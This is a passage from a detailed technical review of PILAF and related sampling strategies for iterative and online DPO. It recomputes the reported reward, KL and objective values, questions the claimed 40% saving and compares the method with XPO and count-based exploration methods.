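| 0.5 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 55 | 98% |

At s = 1, the fixed half-and-half mixture raises the frequency of pairs with an implicit gap of 3, relative to even pairs, by a factor of 3.4. The exact correction is a factor of 5.5, so the practical version corrects the gradient in the right direction but not by enough.

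Giving every prompt equal weight, as PILAF does, could matter more, because in theory a prompt with s = 2 should have 15 times the weight of one with s = 1. Equal weights probably make training more stable, since a few prompts would otherwise dominate each batch, but the overall update may no longer point along the gradient of J. The paper doesn't report s, so it is hard to say how far the practical method departs from the theoretical one.

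### What working token by token changes

The 200-token example is unusually favorable to PILAF because each token's probabilities don't depend on the tokens before it. In real text, an early token affects everything after it. The exact tilted policy accounts for this, whereas the token rule compares the two models only on the next token.

For instance, suppose both models begin an answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. They agree completely after "No", but after "Yes" the policy differs from the reference model, with an average log-ratio of 20 nats over the rest of the answer. With β = 0.1, the exact π₊ multiplies the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" by at least e² ≈ 7.4, so at least 88% of its answers begin with "Yes". Under the token rule, only 50% do, because the two models agree about the first word.

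Liu and colleagues found that mixing logits produced models that behaved much like models retrained with a different penalty. This is encouraging evidence for the token rule, but the gradient argument requires pairs to be generated in exact proportions, which is a stricter test than similar general behaviour.

The decoding settings also change the probabilities. In their iterative experiment, Feng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. In the token example, this raises the first option's probability from 0.8 to 0.879 for ordinary responses, from 0.821 to 0.898 for π₊ and from 0.777 to 0.856 for π₋. The temperature changes the probability more than the tilt does, so even π₋ now gives the likelier token a higher probability than the policy does at a temperature of 1. The online experiment used a temperature of 1. Both experiments also used top-p sampling, which at each position keeps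 only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require a labeller that follows the Bradley-Terry model. If the labeller always picks the better response, the alignment result no longer applies. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO still has a unique optimum for more general preferences, as long as the generator gives every response some probability. But that optimum has no simple formula, and the equation that defines it includes the sampling probabilities. So if the labeller doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, PILAF could change which policy training reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

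The statistical theorem requires much more: some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true reward exactly, training must find the minimum of the loss, and the number of pairs must grow without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. The experiments use an 8-billion-parameter model and 161,000 pairs, or about 50,000 parameters per pair, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

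The hidden constant can also be very large, because it must cover the worst mismatch between how uncertain a comparison is under the policy and how uncertain it really is. If the labeller's true reward gap is 10 and the policy's implicit gap is zero, the constant has to be at least 5,500. The February version of the proof also replaces the current policy with the ideal one in its last step without explaining why. This does little harm when the two are close, but new pairs are collected to improve a policy that is not yet close to the ideal.

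The gradient result is also limited to the policy that generated the pairs, so in Feng and colleagues' iterative setting it applies only to the first of about 1,260 updates in a round. They still report their main saving, about 40% in labelling and computation, for iterative DPO.

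## Four generation strategies compared in both settings

Feng and colleagues compared PILAF with three other data-generation strategies in both iterative and online DPO. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model and prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on the collection's preferred responses produced the reference model, which stayed fixed in every run. They set β to 0.1.

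The labeller was Skywork-Reward-8B, a reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B. During training it only compared two responses at a time, as a person would. The same model scored each policy's answers to 8,550 test prompts every 50 updates, so the results measure how well a policy learned Skywork's preferences. With 161,000 training prompts, batches of 256 and two passes over the data, a full run has about 1,260 updates and 25 checkpoints.

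### What each strategy generates

PILAF was compared with three other strategies. In plain sampling, the policy generates both responses. Best-of-8 sampling ranks eight candidates by implicit reward. Hybrid sampling pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model. This last strategy comes from exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), and the hybrid run also included XPO's small loss term.

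| Strategy | Generation cost per pair | Responses judged per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 |
| Best-of-8, ranked by the labeller | 8 | 8 |
| Best-of-8, ranked by implicit reward | 8 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 2 |
| PILAF | 3 | 2 |

The second row is the usual form of best-of-N pairing, which the team didn't run. The generation cost is the number of times a model has to write out a response. PILAF's is 3, the average of 2 for half its pairs and 4 for the other half, which come from the tilted policies.

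Producing one set of responses to all 161,000 prompts takes 322,000 generations with plain or hybrid sampling, the equivalent of 483,000 with PILAF, and about 1.3 million with best-of-8. The best-of-8 figure leaves out the reference model's pass over each candidate, which the implicit reward requires. That pass is much faster than generation because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

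### Why the iterative test starts in the second round

In the first round of iterative DPO, the generator is still the reference model, so PILAF produces only ordinary pairs.

The other strategies also make no difference to the data in that round. A hybrid pair consists of two responses from the same model, and best-of-8 cannot rank responses because every implicit reward is zero. Only XPO's extra loss term would distinguish any of the four runs.

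Feng and colleagues therefore ran the first round once, with plain sampling, and started all four second-round runs from the resulting policy. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to a single round. It is unknown whether PILAF's advantage would grow or shrink in a third round, when each strategy would start from a policy trained partly on data it had generated.

The online runs also started from the same policy. Even if that policy had been the reference model, it would have differed from the reference model after the first update, so the strategies could diverge almost immediately.

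### The results

The team ran the online comparison twice, the second time from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed set of old preference pairs. The table gives the final reward and KL divergence for each run, with J recalculated from them at β = 0.1:

| Setting | Strategy | Reward | KL in nats | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, round 2 | Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| | Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
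| | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Plain | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| | Best-of-8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.78 |
| | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |
| Online, overfitted start | Plain | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.94 |
| | Best-of-8 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| | Hybrid | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| | PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

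All but one of the recalculated values match the paper's to within rounding. The exception is online hybrid sampling, where the February 2025 version prints −8.96 but the reward and KL in the same row give −8.07. The printed value probably has a wrong digit. Hybrid sampling ranks last in the online setting with either value.

PILAF finished with the highest reward and the highest J in all three settings. Its KL divergence from the reference model was always lower than plain sampling's, but in each setting hybrid sampling or best-of-8 had a lower one still. The paper's tables therefore contradict its introduction, which says that PILAF had a lower KL divergence than all the baselines.

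Most of PILAF's lead over plain sampling comes from its lower divergence. In the iterative setting, its J is 1.38 higher, with 1.02 from a smaller KL penalty and 0.36 from higher reward. In the online setting, its J is 0.69 higher, but only 0.08 of that comes from reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 0.08 higher wins 52% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.36 higher wins 59%. PILAF therefore offers very little gain in the online setting to someone who cares only about Skywork's reward score.

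The paper doesn't report the length of the answers, so part of PILAF's advantage in KL could come from writing shorter ones.

Feng and colleagues report that PILAF and best-of-8 followed similar reward-KL curves in the online setting, but PILAF got further along in the same number of updates. With more training, best-of-8 might have reached the same final reward at the same divergence. On that evidence, PILAF improves faster than best-of-8 and needs less compute to generate data, but it doesn't offer a better trade-off between reward and KL. PILAF's curve was clearly better than those of plain and hybrid sampling.

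### Starting from an overfitted policy

The third set of runs tested robustness. Plain sampling moved quickly away from the reference model while its reward gains shrank. PILAF's divergence fluctuated early, but it ended with a higher reward than plain sampling and a KL divergence about 13 nats lower. Feng and colleagues suggest that interpolating between the two models let PILAF escape a poor region of the loss where plain sampling was stuck.

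PILAF's theory offers a simpler explanation. An overfitted policy probably has widely spread implicit rewards. Ordinary pairs distort the DPO update most when rewards are spread this way, so PILAF has more distortion to correct. PILAF's lead in J over plain sampling was indeed largest here, at 1.75, although 1.34 of it came from plain sampling's very high KL.

The starting point was less of a handicap than the description suggests. All four strategies finished with a higher reward than in the ordinary online runs, and PILAF and hybrid sampling also finished with a higher J. Evidently, either the earlier training on old pairs had taught the policy something useful or the extra updates helped. The experiment shows that plain sampling can let the divergence grow a great deal from such a start, but it doesn't test recovery from a policy that was bad by the labeller's standards.

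### The claimed saving of 40%

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the baselines' final rewards "around halfway through training", which Feng and colleagues describe as about 40% less training time. This reduction doesn't translate directly into lower annotation and computing costs in iterative DPO, though they say it does.

The loop generates and labels every pair before the round's first update, so stopping the updates early does not reduce the amount of generation or labeling. Under the settings in the paper's appendix, the policy makes two passes over the pairs, each taking about 630 updates. At 60% of the run, or about 755 updates, the policy has trained on every label at least once.

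The saving in computation depends on how much of the cost comes from generation. Suppose generation takes a share g of the cost of a round with plain sampling, and updates take the rest. A PILAF run that stops 40% early costs

1.5 × g + 0.6 × (1 − g)

times as much as the full plain run. This is below 1 only if g is less than 44%. If generation is a third of the cost, as in the DOTA experiments when measured in arithmetic operations, PILAF saves 10%. If it is 70%, the share of time implied by OPTune's speed-ups, PILAF costs 23% more.

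A real saving in labels would require giving PILAF only 60% of the prompts from the start. If it still matched the baselines, labelling costs would fall by 40% and computation by about 19% to 30%, using the same two values of g. The team didn't run this experiment, but it's quite possible that it would work. The learning rate is scheduled to decline over the whole run, so a run planned to be shorter would still finish with a low learning rate, which usually helps.

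The 40% figure also applies only to the second of two rounds. The first round used plain sampling for every strategy, so even a real 40% saving in the second would reduce the total number of labels by 20%.

In the online setting, stopping early saves labels because the loop collects them batch by batch. The paper doesn't report the percentage saved. Plain sampling's final reward was only 0.08 below PILAF's, so the saving at equal reward may have been small, though it was probably larger at equal J.

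### How the ranking depends on β

A higher β favours the strategies that stay closer to the reference model. In the iterative setting, PILAF's reward is 0.71 higher than hybrid sampling's, and its KL is 2.15 nats higher. Hybrid sampling therefore has the higher J once β exceeds 0.71 / 2.15, or about 0.33. The same calculation for the other settings gives these limits:

| Setting | PILAF has the highest J up to β = | Strategy with the highest J above that |
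|---|---|---|
| Iterative, round 2 | 0.33 | Hybrid |
| Online | 0.21 | Best-of-8 |
| Online, overfitted start | 0.30 | Hybrid |

PILAF stays first at any smaller β, because it also has the highest reward. The order of the other strategies can change. In the online runs, best-of-8 is ahead of plain sampling at β = 0.1 but falls behind when β is below about 0.06. With the overfitted start, hybrid sampling leads plain sampling by only 0.12 at β = 0.1 and falls behind when β is below about 0.095.

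These limits reweigh policies that were all trained with β = 0.1, so they don't predict the results of retraining with β = 0.3. A higher β would change the weights in the DPO loss, make PILAF's tilts larger, and probably keep every policy closer to the reference model. PILAF could then perform better or worse than the table implies.

Comparing the best checkpoint from each run would be fairer than comparing the final ones. Plain sampling's KL kept growing, so at a high β its best J may have come well before the end of training. The team evaluated the policies often enough to make this comparison, but its tables list only the final values.

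### Iterative and online rewards are not comparable

PILAF finished at −4.88 online and −9.80 in the iterative setting, with the same reward model as the judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 4.92 higher wins more than 99% of comparisons. This gap may not mean that online DPO itself works far better than iterative DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the generator every 10 or 100 updates was usually about as good as refreshing it at every update. Intervals of more than 1,000 updates may be worse, but several other differences in the set-up could also have contributed to the gap.

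The sampling temperature was 0.7 in the iterative runs and 1.0 in the online runs. Feng and colleagues chose the lower value because the responses in iterative DPO become off-policy. A lower temperature makes responses more similar, so the policy may learn less from comparing them.

The number of labels differed too. An online run makes two passes over the prompts and generates new responses each time, for a total of about 322,000 labelled pairs. An iterative round has 161,000 pairs and uses each one twice. The iterative runs also started from a policy produced by a full round of plain sampling.

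Even the KL values may not be comparable between the two settings. The paper doesn't give the temperature it used for evaluation, and if it was 0.7 instead of 1 in the iterative runs, the estimates would be inaccurate. For example, if the policy gives a token's two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL is 0.19 nats. Averaging the same log-ratios over samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 gives 0.30, because those samples contain the likelier option 88% of the time.

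This matters much less for comparisons between strategies within a setting, since all four used the same temperature. PILAF came first in both experiments, but the two can't be used to measure the value of generating at every step.

### The weakness of best-of-8 by implicit reward

In the iterative setting, best-of-8 generated four times as many responses as plain sampling, but its final reward was only 0.03 higher. This is probably because the policy's implicit reward poorly predicted which of its responses were best and worst.

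In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with separate reward models trained on the same pairs. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B each on one preference dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the training dataset's held-out pairs, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the separate reward model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

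One of their tests closely resembles a second round of iterative DPO. They kept the prompts from the training dataset's distribution but replaced the responses with new ones from two Llama-3-8B models, one of them the final policy from RLHF Workflow. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the separate reward model.

The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can use the same language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they calculate the score. Theory and experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the gap arises because the implicit reward relies more heavily on superficial cues from individual tokens. A good answer in unfamiliar words can therefore get a low implicit reward.

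Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give another reason, which applies even on familiar data. A separate reward model only has to learn how good a complete response is. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the right value for an early token depends on how the reference model would continue from there, so the policy has to learn something about the reference model's behaviour as well as the labeller's preferences.

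This can require many more labelled pairs when preferences depend on few features. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. With n labelled pairs, a suitable reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69 / n and 1,000 / n, so DPO could need roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants. This comparison favours the reward model because its estimator is given the number of relevant features. Still, in an experiment with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models also outperformed DPO as the number of pairs fell.

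The consequences for training can be substantial. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, with either kind of reward choosing the winners. Both runs started from the same DPO policy, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.09% on AlpacaEval:

| Labeller | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 11.02% | 11.13% |

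The separate reward model produced more than three times the gain. Relying on the implicit reward should hurt Feng and colleagues' best-of-8 run less, because it only selected the two candidates. Skywork still labelled them, so a bad selection wastes a comparison but doesn't teach the policy a false preference.

Selection by implicit reward has another drawback, unrelated to accuracy, which is that it picks the pairs that already have the largest gap in implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of eight by 2.8. When the labeller agrees with the policy's ranking, a gap of 1.1 gives the pair a weight of 0.24 in the DPO update, and a gap of 2.8 gives it only 0.06. Many updates would then be small, which fits best-of-8's low divergence and low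 reward in the online runs.

Best-of-8 works as intended only if the responses that the policy's implicit reward ranks highest and lowest are actually the best and worst. PILAF also uses the implicit reward but relies less on its accuracy, because the factor PILAF cancels depends only on the policy's own implicit reward gap.

A stronger baseline would have been to fit a separate reward model to the labels already collected and use it to choose from the eight candidates. This would need no more labels than PILAF. The results don't show whether PILAF would beat this baseline, though PILAF would still use less than half as much compute for generation. Feng and colleagues describe how to use PILAF in RLHF with a separate reward model, but report no experiment with that setup.

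### Why hybrid sampling stayed close to the reference model

Hybrid sampling had the lowest reward in all three settings and the lowest KL in two of them. Its extra loss term may have contributed, but the way it forms pairs could produce much the same pattern.

On average, a response from the policy has a higher implicit reward than one from the reference model. The expected gap is β times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. At the end of the iterative run, the divergence from the policy to the reference model was 22.86 nats, so the expected gap was at least 2.3. For a pair with exactly that gap, the weight is 0.09 if the labeller prefers the policy's response and 0.91 if the labeller prefers the reference model's. Pairs in which the policy's response lost therefore had much more influence on training than pairs in which it won, and they moved the policy back towards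 the reference model.

Plain sampling lacks this asymmetry because both responses in each pair come from the policy. When both have become worse than the reference model's responses, the pair doesn't directly correct the policy.

A hybrid run with the ordinary DPO loss would have shown how much of the effect comes from the pairs.

### Noise and missing rivals

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Using 8,550 test prompts limits one source of error, the choice of prompts. If Skywork's scores for individual answers had a standard deviation of 10, the average score would have a standard error of about 0.11. PILAF's lead of 0.33 over best-of-8 in the iterative setting would then be about twice the standard error of the difference. Its lead of 0.08 over plain sampling in the online setting would be well below that error.

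Test-set results don't measure how much the outcome would vary between training runs. The KL differences between PILAF and plain sampling are large, around 10 nats in the iterative runs and 6 online, and have the same sign in all three settings, so it would be surprising if repeating the training reversed them. The smaller differences, including best-of-8's tiny lead in reward over plain sampling, could easily reverse.

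All the runs used a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and results in this field don't always carry over to other models. For example, Tu and colleagues' recipe helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably but Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. The labeller also came from the same base model as the policy, and a human's preferences might be harder for Llama to represent than those of another Llama.

Feng and colleagues left out two rival methods. One trains 20 reward models to represent uncertainty about the labeller's preferences and picks responses from 20 candidates. They estimate that it needs at least six times as much computation as PILAF, which is a fair reason to omit it from an experiment about efficiency.

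The more important omission is a sampling rule very similar to PILAF's, which *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already proposed. Feng and colleagues excluded it because it has several settings to tune. But comparing the two, even with those settings at their published values, would have shown whether PILAF's derivation leads to better results than the earlier rule.

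The earlier paper's rule achieved the best balance of reward and KL among the methods compared on two sets of prompts, Safe-RLHF and the prompts from RLHF Workflow. The agreement between the two papers gives this family of rules some independent support, but both papers used a reward model to label and judge the answers, so it can't show that people would prefer them.

### Later work by Shi and colleagues

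The closest thing to a follow-up is the study by Shi and colleagues, which analyses the PILAF rule mathematically. They derive a result much like Feng and colleagues' own, in which online DPO with PILAF pairs approximately maximises J, up to an error that grows with the scale of the rewards. The bound on the error's coefficient is

δ / (6√3 × σ′(R + δ))

where R is the largest reward and δ is the largest error in the policy's implicit reward gaps. For δ = 1, the bound is 0.9 when R is 1 and 14 when R is 4. PILAF's guarantee is therefore weakest when the labeller has strong preferences that the policy hasn't yet learned.

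They also prove that better sampling can't always make up for a limited policy. If no setting of the model's parameters gives the ideal policy, DPO finds the available policy that best fits the labels, which may not be the one with the highest J. In some such cases, RLHF with an accurate reward model does strictly better than DPO, and online DPO with PILAF ends up no better than ordinary DPO.

Shi and colleagues, however, didn't use PILAF in their experiments. They considered it "very close" to plain sampling at β = 0.1 and used plain sampling instead, but they report no measurement of how close the two were. In Feng and colleagues' results, the two strategies differed by 6 to 13 nats of KL at the same β. Both statements could be true of their own set-ups, because the similarity depends on how far the policy has moved and how long its responses are. Shi and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter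 model with a limit of 256 tokens, while the limit in the PILAF experiments was 896.

One of the experiments is still useful evidence about the problem PILAF is meant to solve. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large over three rounds with each of two losses, generating ordinary pairs for both. The first was the DPO loss, with exact preference probabilities instead of noisy labels. The second, a stand-in for RLHF, was a reward-matching loss like REBEL's, which needs no correction for ordinary pairs.

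They multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. DPO fell further behind the other loss as the scale increased, and was clearly worse at the largest scale. They attribute the gap to the error term in their theorem, but that theorem assumes PILAF pairs. With plain sampling, the gap also comes from the wrong weighting that PILAF is designed to remove.

The experiment therefore supports Feng and colleagues' premise that ordinary pairs can misdirect DPO, and suggests that the harm is small when the reward scale is small. A third run with PILAF pairs would have shown how much of the gap they can close.

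## Other generation strategies tested in these loops

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* introduced the sampling rule that Feng and colleagues left out of their experiments. The rule's formula is nearly the same as PILAF's, but PILAF's theory concerns the direction of each update, whereas the earlier paper works out how many updates DPO needs to reach the ideal policy.

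### Convergence in a simplified setting

The analysis assumes a prompt with a short list of possible responses and a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Training uses the exact preference probabilities and averages the loss over every possible pair, so the sampler only determines each pair's weight. The error for a pair is its true reward gap minus the policy's implicit reward gap. The policy starts equal to the reference model, so no error exceeds 1 at the start.

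The paper compares three samplers:

- The uniform sampler draws both responses at random from the list.
- The reward-guided mixture adds pairs in which one response has a probability proportional to exp(r) and the other a probability proportional to exp(−r).
- The policy-guided mixture replaces r, which a real trainer wouldn't know, with the policy's implicit reward.

After T updates, the largest error is at most 0.588^T with the uniform sampler, 0.5^(2^T − 1) with the reward-guided mixture and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the policy-guided one:

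| Updates | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The uniform sampler's bound converges linearly and takes 29 updates to reach the level that the policy-guided mixture's bound, which converges quadratically, reaches in five.

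The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid. Near the ideal policy, an update with uniform sampling removes a share of the error that depends on the slope at each pair's reward gap. With only two responses and the paper's learning rate, this share is 100% if their rewards are equal and 79% if they differ by 1. A higher learning rate could remove all the error in the second case but would overshoot in the first. When a prompt has several responses with different gaps, no single rate works for all of them, so some error remains after every update. The paper proves this for three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1.

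The mixtures cancel the slope with the same weights as PILAF, based on either the true or the implicit reward gap. A single learning rate then removes the main part of every error, leaving a remainder proportional to the square of the old error. With the policy-guided mixture, an error of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.006.

This advantage matters most late in training. After one update, the policy-guided guarantee is slightly weaker than the uniform one. Real gradients are noisy, which limits how small the error can get. The paper proves that if the noise is small, both mixtures quickly bring the typical error below 14 times the noise level. For the policy-guided mixture, the proof also requires the trainer to discard many tilted pairs with large implicit gaps, including 85% of those with a gap of 3. The paper does not prove that uniform sampling does worse under noise, although it did in simulations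 with 20 responses. In those simulations, the tilted pairs contributed more than the uniform ones, but tilted pairs alone gave no stable advantage.

### Mixing logits in practice

Uniform sampling is useless for a language model because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. To decide which responses matter, the paper proves that the policy's shortfall in J is at most the average error over pairs with one response from the ideal policy and one from the current policy. Since nobody can sample from the ideal policy, the practical rule samples around the current one. Some pairs are ordinary ones. In the others, the two responses come from different mixtures of the policy's logits, h, and the reference model's, h_ref:

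first response: softmax(1.5 × h − 0.5 × h_ref)

second response: softmax(0.5 × h + 0.5 × h_ref)

PILAF would use these weights at β = 0.5. The two mixtures change the token probability of 0.8 in the earlier example to 0.889 and 0.667, while PILAF at β = 0.1 changes it to 0.821 and 0.777.

The larger tilt comes from a loose step in the derivation. The tilt that cancels the slope is the policy-to-reference probability ratio raised to the power β. The paper then raises everything to the power 1/(2β) to return to ordinary sampling temperatures. At β = 0.1, this makes the tilt five times as strong as it should be, so the theorem on fast convergence doesn't cover the practical rule.

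The share of tilted pairs depends on a setting called the reward margin. The paper's formula gives a share of 61% for a margin of 1 and 96% for a margin of 4. But the appendix reports 70% for the set of prompts with a margin of 4 and 100% for the set with a margin of 1, so the two figures appear to be in the wrong order.

### Results on Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt

The experiments ran iterative DPO for three rounds on 10,000 prompts from each of two sources. A 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model trained on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Iterative-Prompt, which comes from Dong and colleagues' recipe. One reward model supplied the preference probabilities and also judged the policies on 2,000 test prompts. The table shows the average over three random seeds after the third round, with win rates measured against the reference model:

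| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF reward | Safe-RLHF win rate | Iterative-Prompt reward | Iterative-Prompt win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | −1.37 | 73.3% | 2.10 | 79.0% |
| Both from the policy | −0.99 | 78.3% | 3.13 | 83.5% |
| One from each | −1.04 | 78.7% | 2.49 | 82.1% |
| Policy-guided mixture | −0.90 | 80.7% | 3.32 | 84.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points are measured against pairs from the reference model. Compared with plain sampling from the policy, the mixture's win rate is only 2.4 points higher on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 points higher on Iterative-Prompt. The Safe-RLHF gain is larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.2 points), but the Iterative-Prompt gain is within it (1.7 and 0.9 points).

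The mixture's lead on the reward-KL plots is less certain because the evaluation used a temperature of 0.1, which may have distorted the KL estimates, as it may have in the PILAF experiments.

Generating responses with the mixture also takes at least 60% more computation than plain sampling for any of the shares above, because tilted responses require both models, as in PILAF.

The baseline in the first row of the table is a control that Kim and colleagues' experiments lacked. Its responses all come from the starting model, but the loop generates new ones every round, so it should have received as many distinct pairs as the other strategies. Plain sampling from the policy still beat it by 5.0 and 4.5 points, so iterative DPO's advantage doesn't come only from having more data.

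The third row helps explain Feng and colleagues' hybrid run, which combined this way of pairing with an extra loss term. Here, every strategy uses the same loss. Hybrid pairs scored 2.8 points higher than plain sampling on Iterative-Prompt after the second round but 1.4 points lower after the third. This fits the idea that pairing with the reference model increasingly holds the policy back as the policy moves away from that model.

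### XPO and responses the model almost never gives

All of these strategies rely on responses that the policy or the reference model already gives fairly often. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) focuses on good responses that the starting model almost never gives.

Suppose the reference model answers A one time in a million and B otherwise, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and β is 0.05. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the ideal policy answers A 99.8% of the time. Under plain sampling, almost every pair is B against B, which produces no update. After 100,000 pairs, the chance that A has appeared at least once is only 18%.

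Xie and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every β below about 0.087. In their construction, plain online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible J for the first ½ × e^(1/(8β)) pairs. That is about 6 pairs at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The theorem doesn't apply at β = 0.1, the most common setting in the experiments on iterative and online DPO.

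Their method, XPO, uses hybrid pairs, with one response from the policy and one from the reference model, and adds a term to the DPO loss:

α × the sum of log π(y | x) over the reference model's responses

Minimising this term makes those responses less likely and shifts probability to others. It follows a principle that reinforcement learning researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty, which says that an agent should act as though untested options were as good as the evidence allows. By trying such an option, the agent either gains reward or learns that the option is worse than it assumed.

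Under the formula for the ideal policy, a response's implicit reward equals its true reward minus β log Z(x), and β log Z(x) is the highest J that any policy can reach on the prompt. For a response with a known reward, a lower implicit reward therefore implies a higher attainable J. The extra term is optimistic because it lowers the implicit rewards of ordinary responses and so favours policies under which better responses must exist.

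In the example, exploration comes entirely from the term in the loss, which lowers the probability of B so that the policy starts to generate A. Hybrid pairs alone wouldn't achieve this, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model and both responses would still be B. Xie and colleagues still consider the pairing important, because drawing both responses from the policy can make exploration fail when β is small. Their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from another fixed model.

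XPO guarantees a shortfall in J of at most √(C / T) after T pairs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. C measures how well the best fixed generator could cover every policy under consideration. In the example it is at most 2, because a generator that gives A and B equally often gives each at least half as often as any policy does. The proof assumes that the trainer finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which is hard because the extra term can create many local minima.

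### How XPO performed

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in Dong and colleagues' iterative loop, with three large rounds, a fixed reference model and two responses per prompt. The baseline was the same method with α set to zero. The table shows the percentage scores on two chat benchmarks, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length:

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, XPO |
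|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO started slightly behind and finished about 2 points ahead on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the benefits of exploration come later. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the final leads could be noise. XPO also scored 76.0% on school mathematics, compared with 72.9% for the baseline and 73.5% for the starting model.

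The two runs differed only in the extra loss term, so any real gain comes from that term. The experiment provides no evidence about XPO's way of pairing responses.

### Rewarding responses that have been rare so far

The next method also puts exploration into the loss. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus for each of the policy's responses:

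α / √(N(x, y) + λ)

N is the number of times the response has appeared, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ close to zero, a response seen once gets ten times the bonus of one seen 100 times. If rewards are a linear function of known features, a closely related bonus guarantees that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

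Counting exact repeats doesn't work for long texts, because almost every one is unique. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate counts with coin flips. Each time a response appears, they assign it a random label of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the labels from a language model's internal representation of the text. If a response has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m labels, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/m. Using several coin flips per appearance makes the estimate more precise. Because the network uses representations instead of exact wording, it can also give a close paraphrase of an earlier response a similar count.

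The experiments used three rounds of iterative DPO, each with a third of a 60,000-prompt dataset. The policy wrote just one new response per prompt, and a small ranking model compared it with two existing responses from the dataset. The best and worst of the three became the pair, and the reference model moved to the latest policy after each round. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

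| Starting model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| | With count bonus | 26.4% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 30.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| | With count bonus | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% |

Bai and colleagues report an increase from 22.19% to 27.21% for Zephyr, but this compares DPO after three rounds with the bonus after two. After three rounds of each, the bonus leads by 4.7 points.

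They credit the gain to better coverage of the possible responses, but the gain appeared before the bonus could have improved the data. In the first round, both methods get their new responses from the same starting model, yet the method with the bonus already led by 5.9 points for Zephyr and 2.8 for Llama. Both leads were slightly smaller by the third round. If the bonus helps, it seems to do so by changing the update directly. Differences in tuning could also have contributed.

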